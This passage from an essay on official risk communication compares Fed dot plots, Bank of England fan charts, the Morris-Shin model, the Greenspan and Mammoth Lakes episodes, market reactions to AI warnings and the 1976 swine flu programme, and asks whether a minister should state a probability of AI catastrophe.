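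Each dot marks the rate that a participant thinks would be right, which may not be the rate she expects the committee to choose. According to the minutes of the June 2026 meeting, reproduced in TrendMacro's *Data Insights* (2026), participants based their projections on their "individual assessments of appropriate monetary policy". Each inflation forecast is therefore conditional on the committee adopting the policy that the forecaster thinks is right. Two participants can both forecast 2% inflation even if one thinks that reaching it will take much higher rates than the other does.

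The chart doesn't link each dot to the forecasts behind it, so readers cannot tell whether a participant wants higher rates because she expects more inflation. Saphir reports that the policymakers accept this criticism. The dots are anonymous, but participants can disclose their own. In April 2024 Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, said he had projected two rate cuts for that year but might end up wanting none.

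A dot also doesn't show how sure the participant is. Warsh told reporters in June 2026 that his colleagues' forecasts were "modal", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). That means each participant chose the outcome she thought most likely, even if she gave it less than a 50% chance. Someone who gives a rate increase a 40% chance, no change 35% and a cut 25% would plot an increase, although she thinks it probably won't be needed.

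### The rules for speaking

A written policy allows participants to explain their personal views in public but requires them to make clear that they aren't speaking for the committee. Alberto Musalem, president of the St Louis Fed, gave the usual disclaimer in *Remarks on the Economic Outlook, the Balance of Risks and Monetary Policy* (Musalem, 2025), saying that these were his personal views and did not necessarily reflect those of his colleagues. The policy also bars participants from describing what other individuals said in the meeting.

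Another rule is that a participant must not tell an investor or an analyst her views on interest rates unless she has already expressed them in public, because the listener could profit from them. Participants must also keep the committee's deliberations confidential. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, resigned in 2017 over a 2012 phone call with a financial analyst. The analyst had brought up a detail of the deliberations, and Lacker kept talking when he should have declined to comment.

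Finally, participants observe a quiet period from the second Saturday before a meeting until the end of the day after it, during which they say nothing in public about the economy or interest rates. This keeps them from lobbying one another through the newspapers just before a vote, and stops a stray remark from looking like a leak of the decision. The committee voted unanimously to reaffirm the policy at its annual review in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes.

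### Kashkari's 60% and 40%

On 26 September 2023 Kashkari, a voting member of the committee that year, published an essay on his bank's website giving his probabilities for two paths of the US economy. The Fed had raised its rate from near zero to between 5.25% and 5.5% in 16 months, and inflation had fallen by about half from its peak of roughly 7%. Kashkari asked whether rates were now high enough to bring inflation back down to the Fed's target.

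He put about 60% on a soft landing, in which the Fed would perhaps raise its rate by another quarter of a point, then hold it until inflation returned to the 2% target, without serious damage to the economy. Inflation was already falling while unemployment stayed low, so this outcome required only that existing trends continue.

He put about 40% on a path in which inflation got stuck above the target. In this scenario, much of the fall in inflation had come from repaired supply chains and people returning to work, and neither could keep lowering it indefinitely. Consumers were still spending freely, and housing and car sales, which normally suffer most when borrowing is expensive, were showing signs of recovery. Perhaps rates weren't holding the economy back as much as they appeared to. If so, the Fed would have to raise them further, possibly by a lot.

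The probabilities carried information that a dot would have hidden. Kashkari didn't say how much further rates might rise on the second path, but suppose it was 1.25 points. The average increase over the two paths would then be

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.65 points.

A dot for the likelier path would have shown an increase of only 0.25.

CNBC began its report with the more pessimistic scenario and called its 40% probability a nearly even chance. Beginning with the 60% scenario would have been just as accurate and would have sounded more optimistic. But the press attributed the figures to Kashkari, not the Fed, and they caused him no visible trouble. He wrote further essays in 2024 on how tight monetary policy was.

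The Fed did not raise its rate again. A year later it began to cut, when unemployment was a little above 4% and inflation was not far above the target. Most people would call that a soft landing, the outcome Kashkari had thought more likely.

The outcome is less clear-cut than that, because inflation never quite got back to 2%. In August 2026 Warsh counted 65 months of elevated inflation, and prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year. A critic could argue that Kashkari's second path was the more accurate diagnosis all along and that the Fed should have raised rates in 2023. Kashkari could reply that inflation stayed high because of later shocks, such as the war with Iran, which pushed up fuel prices. The facts don't show who is right, partly because he had set no deadline for inflation's return to 2%. His 40% was also the probability that the Fed would *need* to raise rates, and its decision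 not to raise them doesn't prove that it didn't need to.

Even on the more favourable reading, one success at 60% is very weak evidence of skill. It favours Kashkari by only 1.2 to 1 over someone who gave each path 50%.

### Declining to give the odds of a recession

Fed chairs have usually avoided doing what Kashkari did. In December 2022, when many private economists thought a recession more likely than not, Jerome Powell, then the chairman, said nobody knew whether one was coming and that it was "just not knowable". None came in the next year. Asked again in March 2025, Powell said the Fed didn't make such a forecast. He added that outside forecasters had raised their estimates of the risk, but that the estimates were still not high. He also said that at any time the chance of a recession within a year might be about one in four.

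Although Powell didn't give his own probability of a recession, listeners learned a historical base rate, the direction in which opinion was moving, and his view that the risk was moderate. He had good reason to withhold his number. If he had said 60% in 2022, reporters would have asked why he was still raising rates, since the Fed could make a recession less likely by stopping. An AI minister who gives a high probability of catastrophe will face the same kind of question. Greenspan gave a probability of about one in three in 2007, but he had left the Fed by then.

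The chair also differs from a Reserve Bank president in speaking for the whole committee. Kashkari was one of 19 participants, whereas Powell was explaining the committee's decision, and people would have treated any recession probability he gave as the Fed's, even with a disclaimer.

### What Warsh has changed

At his Senate confirmation hearing in April 2026, Warsh said, "I don't believe in forward guidance" (Money and Banking, *Warsh's Communications Dilemma*, 2026). He took office in May, and at his first meeting, in June, the committee shortened its statement and removed the guidance. Most participants also didn't want to repeat the earlier hint that rates were more likely to fall than rise, according to the minutes quoted in the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

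Warsh also declined to submit projections, though he encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting theirs. Of the 18 officials who did, one wanted a lower rate by the end of the year, eight wanted no change from the current range of 3.5% to 3.75%, and nine wanted a higher rate, three of them by a quarter of a point. The Fed plots the middle of each range, so the two central dots were at 3.625% and 3.875%. The median was their average, 3.75%, which the Fed published as 3.8%.

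None of the 18 had asked for that rate. A nineteenth dot from Warsh would have moved the median to 3.6% if he wanted no change or a cut, and to 3.9% if he wanted an increase. Either would have been big news because, Saphir reports, President Trump had picked him expecting lower rates. By not submitting a dot, Warsh avoided contradicting either the president or half of his colleagues, but he also made the summary harder for the public to interpret.

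Warsh's *In Our Time* (2026), a speech he gave in August, sets out his reasons. He thinks officials who announce where rates are heading partly commit themselves and then respond too slowly when the facts change. He suggests this may have happened in 2021, when the Fed was slow to act against rising inflation. He also argues that the Fed looks to market prices for information about the economy, but if investors set those prices by listening to the Fed, the prices only reflect the Fed's own opinion. He cites a well-known model in which people give too much weight to public announcements. He quotes Sherman Kent on how useful intelligence should be to decision-makers, but would rather not follow Kent's advice that estimators state their odds.

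The evidence on the dots is more mixed than Warsh's speech implies. He cites research by a Fed economist showing that forecasters and investors are too slow to move away from old dots, which makes their errors predictable. But the same research found that the dots often predicted interest rates better than surveys of private forecasters and several market-based measures. People were right to pay attention to new dots, but they relied on them for too long. Updating the dots more often might help as much as abolishing them.

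Warsh has put the question to a task force on communications under three outside advisers, whom the Federal Reserve (2026) named in July. He hoped most of his task forces would finish by the end of the year. Thomas Hoenig, a former president of the Kansas City Fed, told the Washington Examiner he expected "a much more limited communications framework".

Others want something to replace what Warsh is removing. Musalem thinks the Fed should not communicate without a framework (Koroes, *Fed should avoid communicating without a framework*, 2026). Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, wants the Fed to release staff forecasts and meeting transcripts sooner (Koroes, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, 2026). The Fed now withholds them for about five years. Releasing them earlier would let outsiders judge officials' reasoning without asking anyone for a new prediction.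 The committee will hold its first meeting on strategy alone in October 2027 (Central Banking, *Fed designates October 2027 for its first ‘strategy-only’ meeting*, 2026).

These changes mostly affect what the chair and the committee say, and none of them removes the freedom Kashkari used in 2023. Tim Mahedy, a Fed watcher, observed after the October meeting that a chair's colleagues "don't answer to you and have their own microphones". In *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, Mahedy (2026) agrees with Warsh that published forecasts had started to constrain the officials who made them, but thinks Warsh has handled the reforms badly.

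### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England, by contrast, published probabilities as an institution for many years. From 1996 it presented its inflation forecast as a fan chart, a band of colour that widens further into the future. In later versions, the Bank's rate-setting committee expected that if circumstances like those at the time of the forecast occurred 100 times, inflation would fall in the darkest central band 30 times and somewhere inside the fan 90 times.

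The fan showed how uncertain the committee was as a body, but not who disagreed with whom or why. Inflation was expected to fall outside the fan one time in ten, and the chart didn't show how far outside it might be. In October 2022 inflation reached 11.1%, far above the range the Bank had drawn for that period a year earlier. One miss doesn't prove the probabilities wrong, but people who wanted to know how bad things could get couldn't have learned that from the chart.

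The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he recommended scrapping the fan charts. He argued that their conceptual basis was weak, that they conveyed little the Bank couldn't say more directly, and that the public hardly noticed them. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios showing what it would do if, for example, wages kept rising faster than it expected.

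The Bank has since given the fan charts much less prominence and made more use of scenarios, generally without probabilities. Since November 2025 its minutes have also included a short statement by each of the nine committee members, under their own names. That month they voted five to four to hold rates. The governor, Andrew Bailey, voted with the majority and wrote that he wanted to see whether the fall in inflation would last. Inflation fell further, and in December he switched sides and the committee voted five to four to cut rates. Readers of his November statement already knew what might change his mind, although he had not given a probability.

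Kashkari combined the two methods in his essay by describing two scenarios and giving the probability of each. His figures would have been of little use without the descriptions. Bernanke's complaint about fan charts applies at least as much to a p(doom) stated alone, which doesn't explain how the catastrophe would happen or what the government would do about it.

Mervyn King, the Bank's chief economist when it introduced the fan chart, is now one of the three advisers leading Warsh's communications review. In 2020 he and the economist John Kay published *Radical Uncertainty*, which argues that people often attach probabilities to questions that don't support them. He is therefore unlikely to recommend that every Fed official state probabilities as Kashkari has.

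### Do many voices confuse people?

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, warned in the 2000s that a central bank that speaks with too many voices may end up with no voice at all. Professional Fed watchers partly agree. In a survey reported in Brookings' *Federal Reserve Communications* (2016), 51% wanted the chair to talk more and only 18% wanted less, but more respondents wanted Reserve Bank presidents to talk less than wanted them to talk more. In another survey, reported in Brookings' *Grading Fed communications* (2026), respondents rated the chair's press conference the Fed's most useful form of communication.

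These surveys measure what a small professional audience prefers. Ahmad and Wessel's *Federal Reserve Communications Survey Results* (2026) reports that only 52 of the 291 people approached that year replied. An analyst who must read every speech by 19 officials may be tired of the speeches but not confused by them. Dissatisfaction also seems mild. In Brookings' *Grading Fed communications* (2024), 81% of academics and 54% of private-sector watchers gave the Fed at least a B+ while its officials were freely contradicting one another.

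Evidence about what listeners do is more useful. In 2007 the economists Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher compared the Fed with the European Central Bank, whose officials stuck more closely to a common line. Investors predicted the two banks' decisions about equally well, so public disagreement at the Fed apparently did no great harm. But a later study of dozens of countries by Thomas Lustenberger and Enzo Rossi found that private forecasts tended to be less accurate where central bankers gave more speeches. However, central bankers may talk more when the economy is hard to predict, which would produce the same pattern.

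Fed officials can speak publicly as individuals with little harm, partly because listeners know how much weight to give each of them. Listeners know who chairs the committee, who votes this year and what the last statement said, so they can recognize when a speech is out of line with the rest. A person who hears a minister, a mayor and a government scientist each give a probability of AI catastrophe has no similar way to judge how much weight each one deserves.

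Letting every member speak, usually defended as a guard against groupthink, protects a committee less than one might hope. In March 2021, none of the Fed's 18 participants forecast inflation above 3% for that year, but it exceeded 5%. They had written their forecasts separately, but from much the same data and models. AI advisers who had all read the same surveys could make a similar shared error.

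### How far the comparison reaches

The Fed influences what it forecasts, and so does a government that regulates AI. Each Fed official's forecast assumes the policy that official thinks best. An AI minister could do the same and also give a forecast for the alternative, perhaps a 10% chance of catastrophe if the law stays as it is and 6% if Parliament passes her bill. The four-point difference would be her estimate of how much the bill would reduce the risk, and opponents could dispute it directly. Her influence is much weaker than the Fed's, though, because the most capable models may come from companies in other countries. It is also harder to estimate, because nobody has decades of data on how AI companies respond to regulation.

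She would also have to say whether she was making a forecast or a promise. If she says 10%, a company may conclude that she intends to regulate it, just as the shop owner in 2011 might have heard a promise of cheap credit. She could prevent some of this confusion by saying what she is and isn't committing to.

The second condition mostly fails. A Fed official's forecasts can be checked every few months, so a record builds up. Even Kashkari's loosely worded probabilities could be compared with events within two or three years, but a probability of AI catastrophe by 2050 can't be checked that soon. The dot plot's format would not work either, because each adviser would plot only the outcome they thought more likely. An adviser who puts catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 40% would both plot "no catastrophe", so they would have to submit their probabilities instead.

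The third condition, a committee view beside each personal one, is also missing, and this matters most for a serving official. When Kashkari said 40%, anyone could look up the FOMC's statement and the other dots to see how far he was from his colleagues. Britain and the United States have no comparable official probability of AI catastrophe, so listeners would have nothing to compare a personal figure from Narayan with. A minister is also bound by collective responsibility, while a Reserve Bank president faces nothing like it. An outside member of an advisory panel is closer to Kashkari's situation, if the panel publishes its own view.

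The Fed's rules of conduct would transfer more easily than its forecasts. Staff at the AI Security Institute see new models before the public does, and an investor who learned privately that a staff member was alarmed could trade on that information. An equal-access rule would require staff to express such a view publicly or keep it from investors. A quiet period before the institute publishes its test results for a model would stop a scientist's personal estimate from looking like a leak of those results.

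## What an official's warning does to markets

An official's stated probability can move share prices even if she knows nothing that investors don't, because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. This matters to an investor who plans to sell next month, since the price she gets will depend on what buyers believe by then. Morris and Shin (2002) modeled this situation in *Social Value of Public Information* and found that sensible people can give a public statement more weight than its evidence deserves.

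### Why a public number gets too much weight

In the model, each person estimates an unknown quantity, such as an AI company's true value. She wants her estimate to be close to both the truth and everyone else's estimates. A number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about matching the others. She has two sources of information, her own research and a public announcement, and both contain errors. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a source whose errors are typically four times as large has a sixteenth of the precision. The announcement has precision a, and each person's own research has precision b.

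Someone who cared only about the truth would give the announcement a weight of a / (a + b). People who also want to match one another give it a larger weight,

a / (a + b(1 − r)).

Suppose a = 1 and b = 16, so that the announcement is much less reliable than each investor's own research. An investor's best estimate of the truth then gives the announcement a weight of about 6%. She can't see the other investors' research, but she knows they heard the announcement, so her best guess at their average estimate gives it a weight of about 11%. Her best guess at what they think the others think gives it about 17%. If r is 0.75, she ends up giving it 20%.

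Morris and Shin measure the damage by the average squared distance between people's estimates and the truth. This expected loss is

(a + b(1 − r)²) / (a + b(1 − r))².

With the same numbers, the loss is 2/25, or 0.08. Without an announcement, people would have relied on their own research and the loss would have been 1/16, or 0.0625. The announcement therefore made people's estimates worse, even though it contained some real information. If people had given it only the 6% weight its accuracy justified, the loss would have been 0.059, slightly lower than with no announcement.

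When the announcement is as reliable as people's own research, they still lean on it too heavily, but it does them good:

| With r = 0.75 | a = 1, b = 16 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the announcement deserves | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Weight people give it | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Loss without the announcement | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Loss with the announcement | 0.08 | 0.68 |

Many readers took the model as an argument for official silence, but Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that it mostly supports speaking. At r = 0.75, an announcement does more harm than silence only if it is less than half as precise as each person's own information. If officials are going to speak anyway, making the announcement slightly more precise does harm only if it is less than an eighth as precise as that information, and this limit is lower at every other value of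 r. Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that central banks' information was that bad, because they spend far more on studying the economy than any single investor does.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted this in a reply under the same title and said the remaining questions were empirical, but they had two reservations. First, if people care about little except matching one another, an announcement helps only if it is nearly as precise as their own information. At r = 0.95, it must be at least 90% as precise. Second, officials and the public may share a mistaken conventional wisdom, and an announcement that repeats the mistake can do more damage than a less precise one that is independent of it.

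Later research is divided on whether public announcements help. In Hellwig's model of firms that set prices with different information, they always improve welfare. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, modelled a central bank that can act on the economy as well as make announcements. They found a much stronger case against announcements than Morris and Shin had, presumably because an authority that can act on what it knows gains less by announcing it. The same reasoning may apply to a minister who can regulate AI, whose position is more like the central bank's than a commentator's.

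Which case AI risk resembles depends on who is speaking and about what. A government scientist who has tested unreleased models probably knows more about their dangers than almost any investor, and her figure would be useful even if people overreacted to it. A minister who has read the same surveys as everyone else has little to add, and if the surveys are wrong she will repeat their error with more authority. Neither knows much about the demand for computer chips, though either one's figure may well move a chipmaker's share price. Morris and Shin make a similar distinction for central bankers, who know their own intentions very well but are not obviously good judges of what shares should cost.

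The model also assumes that people know how reliable the announcement is, but they don't know this about a p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside an AI laboratory a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm. Suppose investors in the first example wrongly believe that the announcement is as reliable as their own research, and so give it a weight of 80%. The loss then rises to about 0.64, ten times what it would be if the official had said nothing. This seems a bigger danger than the one Morris and Shin describe, and stating a confidence level would be an easy way to reduce it.

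### Greenspan's "possible" recession

Alan Greenspan had been out of office as Federal Reserve chairman for about a year when he spoke by satellite to a business conference in Hong Kong on 26 February 2007. He said it was "possible" that America would have a recession in the last months of the year, because profit margins had stopped growing, which tends to happen late in an expansion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Fed chairman warns of recession* (2007). He added that most forecasters disagreed and that it was "very precarious" to look so far ahead.

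On the Tuesday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 416 points, about 3.3%. The Washington Times (2007) reported that people blamed Greenspan for part of the fall. The headlines had made things worse. *Greenspan Warns Redux* (Elfenbein, 2007) collected several that morning, including one that had him warning of a "likely" recession.

Much else had happened, though. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that Chinese investors were taking in news of a planned capital gains tax. Mainland shares fell nearly 9%, and other markets that had risen very fast in the previous two months then fell too. History News Network's *Can economists forecast recession?* recounts that weak figures for American home sales and durable goods orders came out within 48 hours of the speech. Roger Kubarych, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the plunge largely reflected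 worry about how much investors had borrowed.

Greenspan may have made investors more willing to sell when they heard about the tax news and the weak orders, but nobody can tell from one day's prices whether that effect accounts for 200 of the 416 points or for five. The same problem arises with the fall in share prices in February 2020, when a health official's warning about Covid coincided with news of outbreaks abroad.

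On Thursday he softened the warning, telling investors in Tokyo that a recession was possible, "but I don't think it's probable". In an interview early in March he put the chance at about one in three. He may not have changed his mind, since an event with a one in three chance is possible but not probable. If he had given the figure in Hong Kong, an editor would have found it much harder to write "likely", and an investor who already put the chance at 30% would have had no reason to react. The market didn't plunge again after the interview, but this is only weak evidence that the number was harmless, because by then investors already knew roughly what he thought.

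Greenspan's warning comes close to the harmful case in the model. He no longer saw the Fed's confidential forecasts, so he was probably no more reliable than other good economists, most of whom disagreed with him. But every investor knew that every other investor had heard him. The Fed had its own view, which limited the damage. On the Wednesday, his successor, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the Fed's outlook had not materially changed, and share prices steadied. The British government had no such view to offer when Irving published his 50% estimate.

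A recession did begin in December 2007, though the economists who date recessions did not settle on that month until a year later. Greenspan's warning may have frightened the market, but it was closer to the truth than most forecasts.

### The volcano notice at Mammoth Lakes

Mammoth Lakes is a ski resort in eastern California, on the edge of a huge volcanic crater. In May 1980, a week after Mount St Helens erupted and killed 57 people, four strong earthquakes shook the area. The ground inside the crater had risen by about 25 centimetres, and swarms of small earthquakes continued into 1982. In May 1982 the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors volcanoes, issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three levels of warning.

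The USGS had meant to tell the town's officials about its volcanic hazard notice first, but they learned of it from the Los Angeles Times just before the Memorial Day weekend. Martha Blair, a planning consultant who studied what followed, found that scientists had worded the notice very cautiously and that people still reacted with anxiety and sometimes exaggeration (U.S. Geological Survey, *Proceedings of Conference XL*, 1987). Supporting evidence took at least two more weeks to arrive. When it did, Miller, Mullineaux and colleagues wrote in *Potential Hazards from Volcanic Eruptions in the Long Valley-Mono Lake Area* that no one could yet reliably predict whether there would be an eruption at all.

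Residents were furious. They called the agency the United States Guessing Survey, and hotels and restaurants put up signs telling geologists to keep out. An estate agent told David Hill, who ran the monitoring, to watch what he said because somebody might put a bomb in his car. *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn’t erupt in 1982* (2022), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, reports this story as Hill told it.

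That article also says that tourism plummeted, dozens of businesses reportedly closed and estate agents claimed that sales had fallen by as much as half. But *Earthquake and volcano hazard notices* (1990) found that the notices had no effect on the number of visitors, although they reduced investment and homeowners believed their houses had lost value. *The Economic Effects of Volcanic Alerts*, by Peers, Gregg and colleagues (2021), examined prices from 1974 to 2016, using the Colorado ski town of Steamboat Springs as a comparison. It concluded that alerts had lowered house prices around Mammoth Lakes in 1982 and 1983, and again from 1991 to 1997, but did not strongly predict the long-run trend. Blair thought the damage was short-lived and no more important than a national recession, bad weather and a glut of new condominiums.

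The losses were therefore real, but smaller than the town believed and hard to separate from its other troubles. The people who bore them also had no claim to compensation. Peers and colleagues point out that the federal government helps pay for disaster damage but offers little or nothing to homeowners who lose money because of an alert.

House prices don't reflect the benefits of the warning. When a stronger swarm of earthquakes struck in January 1983, residents took it seriously and many prepared to leave. The town had only one road out, and within nine months the authorities had approved and built a second. California also wrote an emergency plan for the area. The volcano still hasn't erupted, so nobody has needed the second road to escape, but a town beside an active volcano was right to want one. Local leaders named the new road the Mammoth Scenic Loop. Gary Flynn, the deputy mayor,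 took credit for the name in the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth--at Least on Paper*, saying he saw no reason to draw attention to an escape route.

Flynn and others also wrote letters and made phone calls to get the USGS to change how it released information. In 1984 the agency replaced its three levels with a single formal warning, to be used only when an eruption seemed near. Its director denied the letters had swayed him and said the old system, borrowed from weather forecasting, suited hurricanes better than volcanoes. Scientists who worked on the volcano said headquarters had not consulted them. The change left the agency with no official way to report a danger that was serious but not imminent. Blair thought the agency would probably not have issued a notice in 1982 under the new rules.

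Hill (2002) recalls in *A Color Code for Communicating Volcanic Hazard Information* that during renewed volcanic unrest in 1989, a frustrated local official asked for better guidance short of a full warning. The scientists devised a code running from E to A, which worked well with the authorities but confused the press and the public. In 1997 they switched to four colours, and Hill judged that these worked well during a strong episode of unrest later that year.

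*Earthquake and volcano hazard notices* recommends giving the probability of an eruption over time, which it argues would make notices more useful and avoid disturbing markets unnecessarily. The 1982 notice would have been a good opportunity to do this. Blair says that eruptions in the region occur every 500 to 600 years, or about a 0.2% chance each year. The agency could have published that figure and said that it thought the current risk was higher but couldn't say by how much. Skiers would probably have come anyway, and someone about to build a hotel could have used the figure in their calculations.

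That argument works because the number is small. Readers who see "volcano" in a headline are likely to imagine a risk much higher than 0.2%. A minister who privately thinks the risk from AI is one in a thousand could calm people by saying so. If she thinks it is 30%, the number will frighten them more than "serious risk" would, and she will have to defend it with evidence.

### Share prices and bond yields since 2025

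The closest thing to a market test of AI warnings came on Monday 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon's resignation. Over the preceding days, the heads of the largest AI companies had spoken about serious risks, and some had backed calls for slower development. That day the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 0.6% and the broader S&P 500 fell 0.5%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 3.4%, and the memory maker Micron fell 5.3%. Advanced Micro Devices, another chipmaker, fell 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

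This pattern looks more like fear of lower spending on AI than fear of extinction. A catastrophe that killed everyone would hurt a supermarket's shareholders as much as Nvidia's. But the shares that fell most were in companies that sell chips and equipment to AI developers, which are the companies a slowdown in development would mainly hurt.

The size of the fall points the same way. Consider an investor who had ignored extinction and now accepts a 10% chance of it within ten years, spread evenly. Payments due after the ten years become worth 10% less to her, and earlier ones about 5% less on average. If two-thirds of a share's value lies in the later payments, it should lose

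⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 5% ≈ 8%.

The Nasdaq lost less than a tenth of that. Perhaps investors didn't believe Hubinger's estimate, had already priced it in, or saw no point in hedging against an event after which nobody could collect on the hedge. Some may have taken the warnings as good news for the companies, since AI powerful enough to be dangerous could also be very profitable. Axios noted that people had called Hubinger's post "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

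That Monday was also a poor test of how officials' statements affect markets. The main official statement that day was Trump's post calling AI risks a hoax, which should have pushed prices up if it had any effect. Interest rates had also been rising, which makes data centres more expensive to finance. ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026) reported that by the end of that week the Nasdaq was still up 13% on the year and Advanced Micro Devices was up 155%. Analysts interviewed for the article worried about regulation and borrowing costs.

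A longer study also finds that investors respond to policy. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they discussed, then tested whether shares more sensitive to each kind of news earned different returns. Only misinformation news had a reliable effect. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for the usual influences on returns. But the peaks in that category mostly reflected events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments, so Shen interprets the category as a measure of how clear AI policy is. That interpretation came after the results, so it needs a fresh test. The category for failures of AI systems, the closest to loss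 of control, did not produce a usable measure.

Government bonds should be a better measure of beliefs about the end of the world, because their prices depend less on the fortunes of particular companies. People have little reason to save if they expect to be dead in 20 years or expect AI to make everyone rich, so either belief should raise long-term interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term yields instead fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that forecasters treated as signs of faster progress.

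One reading of the fall in yields is that each AI model release made investors think both extinction and enormous growth were less likely. Another is that releases made the future seem more uncertain, so investors paid more for safe bonds, which lowers yields. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that investors were simply becoming less hopeful about growth. The fall could therefore reflect either less fear or more fear. A company's release of a model is also quite different from an official's announcement of a probability.

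Insurers might reveal more, since they have to price unlikely disasters. In late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. But they were worried that one faulty system could produce thousands of claims at once, and there is no sign that they were reacting to anyone's stated probability of AI catastrophe.

No sound study seems to have measured how markets respond when an official gives a probability of AI catastrophe. A researcher would need many such statements, each timed to the minute and made when there was little other news. Serving officials have given so few numbers that there is almost nothing to study. Until they give more, a minister who is afraid of causing a crash can cite the Tuesday when markets fell after Greenspan's remarks, though most of that fall may have had nothing to do with him.

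## Swine flu in 1976 and Covid in 2020: two public health warnings

Health officials can't wait long for better evidence, because a warning about an epidemic is useful only if it comes early. In 1976 and again in 2020, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to tell people how worried they should be about a new virus. Its officials didn't give the public a probability either time. The first warning led more than 40 million people to get vaccinated against a pandemic that never came. The second came about three weeks before much of the country shut down.

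### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary flu, but in February the CDC's laboratory found that the dead man and a few others had caught a strain that normally infects pigs. Scientists thought a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people worldwide and about half a million in the United States. Hardly anyone under 50 would have had antibodies to the swine strain.

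Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed what happened next from files and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair*, written at the request of the health secretary who inherited the problem. Investigators at Fort Dix confirmed 13 cases of swine flu, including the one death, and blood samples suggested that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits. Investigators found no other outbreak among people anywhere in the world.

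The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, most of those present privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, thought it very likely. A month earlier, he had written in the New York Times that pandemics came every 11 years, a claim based on three pandemics. Nobody argued about probabilities at the meeting, because the experts regarded their estimates as personal judgement and not scientific fact.

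Most of these figures come from interviews a year or more later, when everyone knew no pandemic had come, so hindsight may have lowered them. But some of the advisers had also given their probabilities anonymously to an academic study within weeks of the meeting, which makes it less likely that they invented the figures afterwards.

The experts were also unclear about which event they meant. A pandemic might be mild, but people feared another 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of spread combined with a 2% chance of that severity gives a 0.04% chance, or 1 in 2,500. Someone who gave each a 20% chance would get 4%, a hundred times higher. The advisers could all agree to order a vaccine without finding out how much their estimates of the chance of another 1918 differed.

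David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo recommending that the government try to vaccinate all 213 million Americans within three months. He warned of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter. He also called for a decision within two weeks, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and had to secure a supply of them.

On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked what the probability was. James Dickson, a senior health official, answered, "Unknown." Mathews later explained that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough to act on, since no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. Later that morning he wrote to the budget director that there was evidence "there will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall", and that the virus was projected to kill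 a million Americans. Most of the experts had put the chance at 20% or less, but five days later, with no new cases found, Mathews presented the epidemic as certain.

When President Gerald Ford met his officials a week later, they were more cautious, telling him that a pandemic was possible but its probability was unknown. His papers, however, included Sencer's memo, which used the phrase "strong possibility". Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, refused to give a number except once, when he said "one to 99". He may have meant anything from 1% to 99%, which would have told Ford nothing useful, or odds of 1 to 99, a 1% chance.

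Ford wanted to hear from the scientists himself, so on 24 March he gathered a group including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines, and asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead. Every hand went up. He asked for objections, and after a long silence offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to speak privately. One of the experts later told Neustadt and Fineberg that he regretted not having said that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real.

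Ford then went to the press room and announced a "very real possibility" of an epidemic, adding that no one knew exactly how serious it could be. That was a fair account of what he had heard. But he had learned from the show of hands only that the experts favoured action, not whether they put the danger at 2% or 20%. Russell Alexander, the committee member who had pressed hardest for caution, was not at the meeting.

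### The pandemic that did not come

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died soon after having their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, then explained that about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died each day, so if 100,000 of them had a flu shot, about 10 to 12 would die within 24 hours by coincidence.

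Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have given this figure in advance, and it is hard to disagree, since the probability was based on solid records. Officials had discussed such deaths beforehand but made no plans to explain them, because they thought alerting people might put them off the vaccine.

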